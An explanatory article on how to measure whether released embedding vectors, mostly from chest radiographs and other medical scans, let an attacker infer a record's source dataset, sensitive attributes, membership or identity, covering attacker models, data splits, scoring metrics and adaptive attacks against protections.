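# Measuring how well a released representation hides a record's source dataset and sensitive attributes

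## What is released, and what might an attacker learn from it?

An encoder is a trained model that turns a record, such as a scan, a sentence or a sensor trace, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the record's representation, often called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar vectors to similar records, so two chest radiographs with the same abnormality end up closer to each other than to a normal one. A small classifier can then be trained on the vectors to recognise the abnormality, without using the images.

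Organisations share vectors largely because images are awkward to share. In *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) ran more than 370,000 radiographs from a Boston hospital through a Google encoder and published the output, 4,096 numbers per image. They cite the volume of the image data and the computing it demands as reasons for publishing the vectors. They report that a classifier trained on the vectors performs about as well as one trained on the images, and that a computer without a graphics processor can train it. Each file keeps the identifier of its source image, so a user can join the vector to the rest of the hospital's data. Partly for that reason, only credentialed users who sign an agreement can download the files.

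Privacy is the other reason to release a vector instead of a radiograph, because 4,096 decimals are not recognizable as a picture of somebody's chest. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) shows three kinds of attack that work on embedding vectors or on the encoders that produce them. It also notes how tempting it is to think a vector safer than the raw data because it is "simply a vector of real numbers".

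Suppose a hospital releases chest-radiograph vectors so that others can train a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Detecting pneumothorax is the authorised task, and the release is the set of vectors that outsiders receive, after any protective changes the hospital makes. Some of the patients had a chest tube, which drains air or fluid from around the lung and is visible on the radiograph. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this case from 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. It treats the tube as the private fact because the tube reveals past invasive treatment, which the detector's users don't need to know about.

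An encoder's vectors can reveal tubes even if nobody trained it to look for them. Google's *CXR Foundation* documentation, which describes a later version of the encoder behind the Boston vectors, lists finding pneumothorax, detecting devices and discovering misplaced tubes as uses of the same vectors. The hospital wants outsiders to be able to find pneumothorax but not devices or misplaced tubes.

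The attacker is anyone who tries to infer from the release something the hospital did not mean to disclose. One attacker that He and colleagues suggest is a participating site that knows from its own clinical records which of its patients had tubes, and uses those records to infer who else did. Labelled data that the attacker already holds, like these records, is called auxiliary data. In a test, the hospital plays the attacker by training a model on similar data and measuring how well it infers the undisclosed information.

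### What the attacker may be after

When several hospitals pool their vectors without saying which came from where, an attacker may try to work out the source of each one, which is called origin inference. Radiographs carry strong marks of their source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that learned to identify, from the image alone, which of four public collections a radiograph came from. It was almost always right, where random guessing gets 25%. The likely causes are scanner hardware, acquisition protocols, image processing and text markers in the picture. Vectors can inherit such marks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes a simple check for vectors of tissue images, which predicts a vector's medical centre from the centres of the three most similar vectors.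 Identifying the source matters most when it is a specialist centre, since a vector from a cancer centre probably belongs to a cancer patient.

*Data Origin Inference in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term differently, to mean inferring whether a given source, such as one phone user or one author, contributed any data to a model's training set. For a release, the term means inferring which source a particular record came from.

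Attribute inference means trying to learn a sensitive fact about one record, here whether the patient had a chest tube. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tried to infer patients' recorded sex from vectors that five public encoders computed from brain scans. They trained a classifier on some people's vectors and tested it on other people's. With the most revealing encoder, the classifier averaged 90.9% accuracy across the two sexes on one dataset and 95.5% on another, although no encoder's training goal was to predict sex. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that some researchers have also used "attribute inference" to mean guessing a property of a whole training set, such as the proportion of women in it, which reveals nothing about any one woman.

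In membership inference, an attacker who already knows something about a record tries to determine whether it was in a particular dataset. If the dataset includes only people with a sensitive attribute, membership reveals that attribute. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a cancer. Anyone who establishes that a person's record was used to train the model learns that the person has cancer. The dataset can also be the release itself. If the encoder is public and the hospital releases its vectors unaltered, an attacker with a copy of a patient's radiograph can compute its vector and look for an exact match.

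Usually the attacker will have a different image of the same patient, from another clinic or another year. Matching the two images is called linkage. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person, and it was right on 95.55% of 100,000 test pairs. A variant still recognised 86% of same-person pairs taken twelve years apart. Vectors can be linked too. With the riskiest of Bajar and colleagues' five encoders, the nearest other scan belonged to the same person 99% of the time in one dataset and 92% in the other. Linkage becomes re-identification only when the attacker's own image has a name attached. The attacker can then connect that name to everything filed with the released vector, including the diagnosis.

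The most ambitious goal is reconstruction, or rebuilding the record itself. Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words of a sentence from its vector. For the hospital, the equivalent would be recovering a picture of the patient's chest.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets three criteria for anonymous data that overlap with this list: no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual, no linkage to records elsewhere, and no specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that meets all three can safely count as anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. An inference is "meaningful" only if it relies on the released data and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the population. That condition will matter for the chest tube, because doctors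 often treat a collapsed lung with one.

### The record behind the vector and the data behind the encoder

A release can affect both the patients whose radiographs the hospital turned into vectors and the patients whose images trained the encoder, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

Keeping a hospital patient's image out of the encoder's training set does not protect that patient once the image's vector is public. None of Bajar and colleagues' encoders was trained on either of the two scan collections, yet the linkage and the sex prediction still worked.

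The model itself can expose the people in its training set. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* examines an attack that needs no released vectors. The attacker reconstructs the training images' vectors from the parameters of a fine-tuned model, then turns those vectors back into images. Membership inference, in its original form, also concerns training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) distinguishes it from attacks that deduce a feature of an input from a model's output. Those attacks work the same way whether or not the record was used to train the model, so they reveal nothing about membership.

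The pneumothorax detector can also leak information about the patients whose vectors trained it. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained 200 small classifiers on chest X-ray vectors and ran membership inference against the patients in the training data. The strength of demographic encoding in the vectors explained almost none of the variation in patients' vulnerability, and the choice of classifier mattered much more. On one encoder's vectors, the attack scored 0.694 against a simple linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger network trained for longer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two classifiers diagnosed about equally well. A hospital therefore learns almost nothing about this second risk by testing its vectors for tubes and sex, because the risk depends on choices that recipients make later.

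The same person can face both dangers, because the Boston collection whose vectors Sellergren and colleagues published also supplied 243,324 images for training Google's later version of the encoder.

### Scoring a guess

The radiographs from He and colleagues provide real counts for calculating the usual scores. Of the 19,237 images, 1,423 show a chest tube, 3,196 show a pneumothorax and 1,253 show both. An attacker who never looks at the vectors and knows only who has a pneumothorax could guess "tube" for exactly those patients.

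| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker guesses "tube" | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| Attacker guesses "no tube" | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

The scores follow from the counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right: 17,124 of 19,237, or 89.0%.
- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of tube patients the attacker finds: 1,253 of 1,423, or 88.1%.
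- The false-positive rate is the share of patients without a tube whom the attacker wrongly accuses of having one: 1,943 of 17,814, or 10.9%.
- Precision is the share of "tube" guesses that are right: 1,253 of 3,196, or 39.2%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share right among tube patients (88.1%) and the share right among everyone else (89.1%): 88.6%.

An attack with 89.0% accuracy is less accurate than answering "no tube" for every patient, which scores 92.6% because only 7.4% of the images show a tube. A coin toss is right half the time, and guessing "tube" at random for 7.4% of patients is right 86.3% of the time. "Accuracy at chance" therefore means little unless the evaluator says how common each class is and which kind of blind guessing is the baseline. Balanced accuracy removes this problem because all three kinds of guessing score 50% on it.

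The same problem arises in origin inference, but with more classes. With four source datasets, chance is 25% if the datasets are equally large or if the evaluator averages the success rates for each dataset. If one dataset supplies 70% of the records, an attacker who always names it is right 70% of the time. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell three mammography collections apart, reports balanced accuracy for this reason.

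Precision also depends on how common the class is. If half of the patients had tubes, the attacker in the table, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision of 89.0% instead of 39.2%. This matters especially for linkage results. Half of Packhäuser and colleagues' test pairs showed the same person, and on those pairs the network's precision was 98.1% and its false-positive rate 1.8%. If an attacker ran the network on 100,000 images of strangers in search of one patient, the same false-positive rate would produce about 1,800 false matches. The attack could still be useful, because the attacker can rank the candidates and look only at the best one. When Packhäuser and colleagues ranked images by similarity, the top image showed the right patient 99.6% of the time.

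Most attack models give each record a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a "tube". A lower threshold finds more tubes but also wrongly labels more patients as having one. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen patient with a tube a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect attack gets 1. Guessing gets 0.5 however rare tubes are, because each comparison uses one patient of each kind. For a yes-or-no rule like the one in the table, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.886 here.

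All these scores measure how often a guess is right, so they suit questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether there is a tube, which of four hospitals a record came from, or whether it is a member. Reconstruction needs measures of closeness instead, because a rebuilt radiograph is practically never identical to the original. The evaluator computes a reconstruction error, such as the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images. Even when this error is large, the representation can still leak sensitive information. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) shows how to get tags and readable descriptions of an image from its compressed vector without rebuilding the image, including from commercial encoders. A correct description of a chest radiograph could well mention the tube.

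## How is an inference attack on a representation built?

The hospital can simulate the attack with ordinary supervised learning. It trains a classifier on vectors whose tube status is known, then uses it to predict the status of the rest. The hard part is setting up the data and training so that the classifier's score predicts how well a real attacker would do.

### Freezing the release and describing the attacker

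The hospital first freezes the release. It chooses an encoder and, if it wants one, a protective change, then produces the vectors exactly as it would publish them. For example, He and colleagues fit an eraser, a formula that alters vectors to remove a chosen attribute, and apply the same formula to every vector. If the hospital later changes the protection because an attack succeeded, the old score no longer describes the release, and the hospital must attack again with records that played no part in the change.

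The score also depends on what the attacker knows, so the hospital writes that down:

- The encoder. Many encoders are public. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, let their attacker run the encoder on any input without seeing how it works inside.
- The protection method. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, call an attacker who doesn't know the method "static" and one who does "adaptive".
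- Labels. The participating site, for instance, has tube records for its own patients.
- Other columns. He and colleagues also test an attacker who sees each patient's true diagnosis next to the vector, whether or not the hospital would publish it. That attacker has at least as much information as any real one would get.

The tester then builds a training set that pairs each vector with the right answer. The participating site can match its patients' published vectors to their tube records. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that this requires a key joining the two files. Someone who holds both files but cannot match them cannot train on them. An attacker without a key can instead collect labelled radiographs from elsewhere and run them through the encoder. Song and Shmatikov note that these records need not come from the same dataset as the target. The participating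 site still has a large advantage because it trains on vectors that the hospital has already protected, so it never needs to find out how the protection works.

### Dividing the records

All records of one person must stay on the same side of every split. A patient with a chest tube may have several radiographs taken over a few days. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the attacker can recognise the patient and recall that they had a tube, without learning anything about tubes. The risk is real because Bajar and colleagues found that vectors often identify the person.

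*CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) tests a method that rewrites sensor data to hide a private attribute while keeping a useful one. In one of its datasets, 24 people carried a phone while walking, jogging or using stairs, and repeated each activity 15 times. The training set contains the first nine repeats and the test set the last six, so the same 24 people appear in both. A classifier inferred gender from the raw data with 93.52% accuracy, but some of that success may come from recognising how a particular person walks, so it could do worse on people who weren't in the training data.

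The records also have several jobs to do, and each job needs its own people. He and colleagues divide the patients into five groups and use each group in turn as test data. In each round the work falls out roughly like this:

| Job | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Fit the protection, and train classifiers for the authorised task | 58% |
| Choose among the classifiers for the authorised task | 6% |
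| Train the attackers | 14% |
| Choose among the attackers | 2% |
| Score the chosen attacker | 20% |

Their eraser shows why the protection's data should be kept apart. A linear classifier trained and scored on the records used to fit the eraser gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, whatever the eraser does to other people's records. In an experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", the same kind of classifier scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people. Choosing among attackers also needs its own data, because if the tester tries ten attackers on the test data and reports the best, part of the winning score is luck.

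As a further precaution with the faces, He and colleagues explored on 20% of the people and left the other 80% untouched until they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis. They had no such reserve for the radiographs, and they say exploratory runs had already used those data.

### Training the attackers and choosing one

He and colleagues train two kinds of attacker. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so it finds only linear patterns. A small neural network can also find nonlinear patterns. On the erased face vectors, the linear attacker scored close to what guessing would achieve, but the network scored between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the encoder. A hospital that tried only logistic regression would have concluded that the erasure was almost complete.

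A network's results vary with its random starting values, so they average the predictions of three training runs. They stop each run when its score stops improving on the validation data, the 2% of the data set aside for making such choices. Then they pick the attacker that does better on the same validation data.

This last step went wrong with the radiographs. Two per cent of the patients is only about 300 images, and between one and nine of those show a tube without a pneumothorax. That was too few to choose the attacker by the measure that mattered, how well it spots tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A cruder measure was used instead, and it sometimes ranked logistic regression first when the network was better. For two of the three encoders, the chosen attackers scored 0.671 and 0.648, while the network alone would have scored 0.723 and 0.731. The scores of all the attackers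 therefore belong in the results, along with the score of the chosen one.

### Telling a leak from luck

An attack on a small test set can score above 0.5 by chance. To measure by how much, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels in the attacker's training data among patients with the same diagnosis, which broke the link between the labels and the vectors. They trained the attacker on the shuffled labels and scored it against the true ones. After 20 such runs on the radiographs, they estimated that only the top 2.5% of scores would be more than 0.0785 above guessing. For the faces, where they had far more data, the margin was 0.0233. A score of 0.56 would therefore be a sign of leakage on the faces, but an attacker that had learned nothing could reach it on the radiographs.

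Shuffling shows how noisy the attack is, but not how much of its success came from side information rather than the representations. To measure that, the tester needs a control attacker that receives the same side information as the real one but no representations. *LatentDx* (2026), which describes a system that lets hospitals exchange a model's internal representations to diagnose rare diseases, includes such a control.

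The score also needs an interval that reflects how many people are in the test, because ten radiographs of one patient are not ten independent pieces of evidence. He and colleagues draw patients at random from the test data, with replacement, until they have a new test set of the same size, and compute the score again. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. On the unprotected radiograph vectors, the tube attack scored 0.934, with an interval from 0.922 to 0.944. As they acknowledge, this interval leaves out the variation from retraining the attacker. Yang and Ardakanian instead report the spread over five runs, which does not measure how the result would change with 24 different people.

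### Why the attacker must train on protected vectors

Suppose the hospital tries to protect its vectors by reversing the order of the numbers in each one. A tube classifier trained on the original vectors would now fail, because the numbers it relies on have moved. But the reversed vectors contain all the same information, and a classifier trained on them would work as well as the first one did on the originals. A low score from a classifier trained on unprotected data may therefore only mean that the protection has rearranged the information.

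Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the problem can remain even when the attacker sees protected vectors. They trained an encoder on tweets to predict whether the mood was positive or negative. At the same time, they trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the encoder's vector, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. An algorithm assigned the race labels using location and wording, so they follow dialect closely. Half of the tweets belonged to each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, and the protection looked complete.

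Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its vectors. With the same architecture and tweets as the adversary, the new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the training, accuracy was 59.7%. It had been 64.5% without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information. Results were similar for three other pairings of task and attribute, with fresh classifiers reaching between 57.3% and 63.1%.

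The fresh classifier probably did better because it trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained against one that kept changing to defeat it. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight and used up to five adversaries at once. Some of these changes reduced the leak, but none eliminated it. They concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and has to be checked with a separately trained attacker.

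Li and colleagues measured how much difference it makes when an attacker retrains against several common protections. The released data are gradients, the adjustments to a shared model that a participant computes from its own records and sends to the others, but the attack works the same way on vectors. The records came from the US census, and the attacker tried to infer the sex of the people behind each gradient. The adaptive attacker applies the protection to its own labelled examples and trains on the result. The paper reports the attacker's "advantage", which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always being right.

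Without protection, the attacker's advantage was 0.9363. One protection keeps only the largest 1% of the numbers in each gradient. It cut the static attacker's advantage to zero, but the adaptive attacker still had 0.7841. Another protection adds small changes chosen to fool a classifier. It also stopped the static attacker, but the adaptive attacker got a perfect score, which was better than with no protection. Li and colleagues explain that the changes depend on the attribute they are meant to hide, so an attacker can learn to read the attribute from them.

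Some tests still rely mainly on a static attacker, seven years after Elazar and Goldberg's paper. For example, Yang and Ardakanian compare methods by their "privacy loss". They train a classifier on raw data, apply it to protected data, and report how far its accuracy is from that of random guessing, which they define as one divided by the number of classes. For gender in the walking data, privacy loss fell from 43.52 percentage points to 0.02.

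In the same paper, Yang and Ardakanian also ran a rival method, MaSS, on vectors computed from recordings of spoken digits. The protection is supposed to preserve the digit. A classifier trained on the original vectors recognised 10.28% of the protected digits, about what guessing among ten digits would give, but after further training on protected vectors it recognised 97.72%. If the digit had been the secret, the static test would have wrongly suggested that it was well hidden.

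Yang and Ardakanian do retrain the attacker in one experiment, for gender in the walking data. The retrained classifier was right 54.00% of the time and a larger one 57.00%, so the loss was 4 to 7 points instead of 0.02. They consider this close to guessing, and it may be. If 14 of the 24 people were men, always answering "man" would be right about 58% of the time, but if men and women were equally common, 57% would be a small leak. The metric cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that all classes are the same size. For speakers' accents, that assumption made the metric overstate the leak. It showed a loss of 47.35 points, but the classifier was mostly naming the most common accent, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 5.82%.

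The retrained attackers did little better than guessing, even though the same 24 people were in their training and test data. This counts in the method's favour, but the evidence that it withstands an attacker who has seen its output comes from one attribute in one small dataset.

### Stronger attacks on censored vectors

Song and Shmatikov used the term "overlearning" for when a model trained on a simple task also learns to recognise sensitive attributes unrelated to that task. They trained encoders on 80% of each of seven datasets and tested on the other 20%. The attacker held labelled auxiliary data half the size of the training set, computed the encoder's vectors for it, and trained a small network to predict the sensitive attribute from those vectors.

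They repeated the attack on encoders trained against an adversary, much as in Elazar and Goldberg's work, which they call censoring. Then they added a step to help the attacker. It trains a model of its own to predict the private fact from the original records, with no censoring. It also trains a translator, which turns a censored vector into an approximation of what its own model would have computed for the same record. The attacker then makes its guess from the translated vector. Four of the datasets show the pattern, with accuracy in per cent:

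| Records | Encoder's task | Private fact | Naming the most common answer | Uncensored vectors | Censored vectors | Censored, then translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Identity, among 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Photographs | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
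| Tweets | Author's age | Author, among 151 | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |

In every row, translation recovered part of what censoring had hidden. For identity, the attack on censored, translated vectors even beat the plain attack on uncensored ones. Censoring is unlikely to have added information about identity, so the plain attack had probably missed a good deal of the identity information in the uncensored vectors.

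Leaving an attribute out of the training data does not reliably hide it either. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then inferred race from the vectors of a mixed-race group. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as with a mixed training set. They also found much more leakage from censored vectors than an earlier study had, which they attributed to that study's weaker attacker, a logistic regression.

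### How much data the attacker has

An attacker can do well with few labelled records. In Li and colleagues' census experiment, 100 were enough for an AUROC of 0.92. This result does not carry over directly to a hospital's vectors, because each gradient in the experiment summarised 16 people of the same sex. Averaging over a group emphasises what its members share over their differences, and the attack improved as the groups grew. A vector from a single radiograph involves no such averaging. In He and colleagues' test, the attacker trained on roughly 2,800 images, about 200 of them with a tube.

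A tester should run the attack with several amounts of auxiliary data. If the score is still rising at the largest amount, an attacker with more records will do better than the tester did.

Repeated observations of the same person also help the attacker. Suppose men and women are equally common, and each of three vectors from one patient suggests a 70% chance that the patient is a man. If the vectors are independent given the patient's sex, the attacker can multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 to get 343 to 27, or a 93% chance. Li and colleagues' attacker combines gradients from successive rounds of training in this way, and on most datasets it beat an attacker who saw any single round. Errors in the separate estimates also accumulate, which limits the gain. With only 100 labelled records, using ten rounds was no better than using five.

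In the hospital's case, this makes sex easier to infer than a chest tube, because sex is normally the same in every image of a patient, while a tube may appear in only some of them. Two radiographs of a patient from the same afternoon are nearly identical, so multiplying their odds would make the attacker overconfident. If a release holds several vectors per person, the tester should score guesses about people as well as about single vectors.

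### The gap to the best possible attacker

A Bayes-optimal attacker would know the true probability of a tube for every possible vector and would always make the best guess. Nobody can train that attacker. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on what the optimal one could do, as Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a review of data minimisation (the principle of collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires). They say the trained attacker is limited by the type of model, the difficulty of training it well, and the number of original, full-detail records available for training.

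A flawed test can make the lower bound too high. If the attacker was trained on data from the test patients, or the tester chose it by its test score, it can appear to do better than even the optimal attacker would on new patients.

A seemingly minor choice in building an attack can greatly change how well it performs. Li and colleagues added random noise to gradients and attacked them with a classifier that first had to shorten each gradient. When it did so by keeping the largest value in each short run of numbers, its AUROC was 0.30 and its advantage was almost zero. When it used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, its AUROC was 0.98 against the same noise. Lowering that to 0.70 took about fifteen times as much noise. The score of 0.30 should itself have been a warning, because an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the attack ranks cases the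 wrong way round. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.70.

Staab and colleagues want theoretical limits on this gap, but current work estimates it by experiment. A hospital would therefore try several kinds of attacker, including one designed against its own protection. Staab and colleagues also recommend reporting each attribute separately, since 80% accuracy means something different for a yes-or-no fact than for a patient's exact age. Even the optimal attacker maximizes accuracy over the whole population, so a low score does not guarantee that any particular patient is safe.

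## How is it measured whether a record's source dataset can be recognised?

Suppose the hospital in the pneumothorax example and three others publish their vectors as one pool without hospital names. To test whether outsiders could tell which hospital each vector came from, an evaluator trains a classifier to predict the hospital from the vector and scores it on new patients. This is the same procedure as for chest tubes, with the hospital's name as the label.

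Papers on "origin", "source" or "membership" often ask something else, and each question has its own attack:

| Question | What the attacker examines | Accuracy of blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of K datasets did this record come from? | The record's vector | 1 in K, if the datasets are equally large |
| Was this record in one particular dataset? | The dataset's vectors, or a model trained on the dataset | 50%, if half of the test records were in it |
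| Which participant in a joint training project held this record? | The model that each participant sends in | 1 in K, if each participant holds the same number of test records |
| Did this person or organisation contribute to a model's training data? | The model's response to other records from the same origin | 50%, if half of the tested origins contributed |

The answers can differ for the same encoder, which may make every hospital's vectors recognisable without having trained on any of them.

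### Naming the dataset from the vector

Vectors of tissue images are among those that most clearly reveal their source. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* describes a test with 2,000 small image patches, cut from slides of five kinds of cancer from five medical centres. The researchers computed vectors for the patches with eleven encoders and trained logistic regression to name the centre. It was right for 69.2% of patches with one encoder and for between 93% and 99.3% with the other ten. Always naming the largest centre would be right for 25%. Logistic regression named the cancer type correctly for 48.6% to 83.0% of patches, and with every encoder it was less accurate on cancer type than on centre.

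The design may slightly overstate the attack's success. Each slide supplied ten patches, and the paper describes five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each slide's patches in the same fold, so the classifier may have recognised some slides instead of their centres.

The same paper proposes a "robustness index" that doesn't require training an attacker. For each patch, it takes the 50 most similar vectors and counts how many share the patch's cancer type and how many share its centre. It then sums each count over all patches and divides the first total by the second. The encoder Virchow2 scored 1.2, the only value above 1, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The index is a poor measure of privacy because an encoder can raise its score by separating cancer types better without hiding the centre any better. Logistic regression on Virchow2's vectors still identified the correct centre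 for 95.7% of patches.

Text can also reveal its source dataset. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) tried to recognise which public collection a conversation between a person and a chatbot came from. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections and removed duplicates, because one collection contains another. They also hid the chatbots' replies and deleted markers that would give away the source, such as the placeholders one collection uses instead of names. A frozen language model, Qwen2.5-7B, converted the remaining text into vectors, and a linear classifier predicted the collection from them. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

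On three of the collections, Suh and Chang varied what the classifier could see, which shows where the marks are:

| Input | Accuracy (random guessing: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| The user's messages, markers deleted | 72.5% |
| The same, with the chatbot's replies | 94.2% |
| The same, with the markers restored | 78.7% |
| The user's first message only | 68.8% |
| Only the number of turns and the user's word count | 38.8% |

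Deleting the markers and hiding the replies tested whether the users' own words differ between collections. An organisation testing a release should instead score exactly what it publishes. If it computed its vectors from whole conversations, 94.2% would be the relevant figure, and the cleaned test would understate the leak by more than 20 points. The attack still reached 65.3% with 400 labelled conversations per collection instead of 40,000.

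Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a similar test on 18 collections of prompts, some harmless and some written to make a chatbot misbehave. The vectors were a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Logistic regression identified the correct collection for 89.1% of prompts using activations from the last layer and 86.4% using those from layer 27. Always guessing the largest collection would be right about 14% of the time.

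Fomin then passed the layer-27 activations through a sparse autoencoder, which converts each vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Logistic regression on these features was right 96.6% of the time. The autoencoder only transforms the activations, so it cannot add information about the source. The attack on the untransformed vectors could therefore have been about ten points more accurate.

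### Scores for many sources

With more than two sources, a single accuracy figure can hide which of them the attack exposes. Take an invented pool of 1,000 records from two general hospitals, A and B, and a cancer centre, C. A table that sets true sources against guesses is called a confusion matrix:

| True source | Guess: A | Guess: B | Guess: C | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650 | 40 | 10 | 700 | 92.9% |
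| B | 90 | 105 | 5 | 200 | 52.5% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 80.0% |
| Total | 750 | 155 | 95 | 1,000 | |
| Precision | 86.7% | 67.7% | 84.2% | | |

Accuracy is 83.5%, but always guessing A would give 70%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the three recalls, is 75.1%, while any blind guessing would give 33.3%.

Macro-F1 also takes precision into account. A source's F1 score is twice the number of its records guessed correctly, divided by its number of records plus the number of times the attacker guessed that source. For the cancer centre that is 160 divided by 195, or 82.1%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average across sources, here 77.0%, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one. Unlike balanced accuracy, it has no fixed chance level. Always guessing A gives 27.5% in this pool, but the figure changes with the pool's proportions, so the evaluator has to compute the baseline for each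 pool.

When the attacker guesses C, the guess is right 84.2% of the time, and the attacker finds 80 of the cancer centre's 100 patients. These figures matter most to those patients, and they can be read only from the matrix, not from the averages.

Suh and Chang's confusion matrix shows that their classifier recognised some collections far more often than others. They tested the same number of conversations from each collection, so their accuracy of 53.3% is also the balanced accuracy. The classifier recognised 86.0% of the conversations in a collection where paid workers followed instructions when talking to a chatbot, but only 25.7% of those in the larger of two collections from the same free chatbot service. It mostly mistook these for conversations from the smaller collection. A third collection received 21.8% of all guesses but supplied only 14.3% of the records, so a guess naming it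 deserved less trust.

Another approach is to score the sources two at a time. In *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, Serra, Mainas and colleagues (2023) used brain scans from an international autism study to train a separate classifier for each pair of sites. They computed each classifier's AUROC and reported the median and quartiles over all pairs.

A pairwise score measures how well an attacker can identify a record's site after narrowing the candidates down to two. An attacker choosing among 20 sites will name the right one less often than the pairwise scores suggest. The median can also hide extreme scores. With 36 sites there are 630 pairs, and a classifier could still separate a few of them perfectly when the median is 0.5. The median is the wrong number to report if one of the sites in those pairs is the cancer centre.

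### When the sources hold different patients

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network to name the site each brain scan came from, using 1,880 scans collected at 41 sites to study Parkinson's disease. It was right for 85% of held-out scans. They then matched the distribution of brightness in every scan to that of a reference brain, a common way of making scans from different machines comparable, and a new network trained on the result also scored 85%. When they discarded brightness entirely and kept only a map of how much each part of the brain had to be stretched or shrunk to fit a standard brain, the site was still recognisable in 54% of cases.

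As a baseline, networks were trained on scans shuffled into ten artificial sites of equal size, and they were right about 10% of the time. This shows that the method does not find sites where there are none. However, it does not give the chance level for the 41 real sites, which differ greatly in size, so always naming the largest could be right much more often than 1 time in 41. Training the network on shuffled labels while keeping the real site sizes would have been a closer comparison.

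Scanner distortion may partly explain why the shape of a brain reveals where it was scanned, but the sites also recruited different people. One study enrolled newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients, and another tried to represent all stages of the disease. From the shape maps, the network recognised the site of 74% of healthy participants and only 32% of patients. In a statistical test, disease status and scanner type both contributed significantly to the success of all three networks, and age contributed to the one that used only shape.

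Sources also cover different periods, and older collections reflect older machines and treatment habits. A vector that is useful for diagnosis must reflect the patient's condition, so if one hospital treats mostly cancer, that alone will make its vectors recognisable. Hiding the hospital completely would mean hiding some of the diagnosis as well.

An attacker may recognise a cancer centre by traces of its scanner or by its patients' tumours. The difference doesn't matter to the patient, but it matters to the evaluator because the remedies differ. Correcting the images can remove traces of a scanner, but differences between patients will stay in any release that remains useful. A site classifier's score should therefore come with an estimate of how much of it is due to legitimate content, such as these differences between patients.

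The simplest way to get such an estimate is to restrict the test to comparable people. Serra and colleagues trained and tested their site classifiers only on participants without autism, so the classifiers could not identify a site by its proportion of autistic people.

Suh and Chang matched their collections instead. They had a language model label each conversation by what the user wanted, its topic, and how later messages related to earlier ones. For each pair of collections, they then selected equally large subsets with the same mix of labels, numbers of turns and message lengths, and trained and tested again. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 74.9% for one pair, from 86.2% to 83.2% for another and from 83.4% to 77.4% for the third. Guessing would get 50% for each pair. The matched properties therefore accounted for only a small part of what made the collections recognisable. The remaining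 accuracy is not necessarily an artefact, because the collections may also differ in ways that nobody thought to label.

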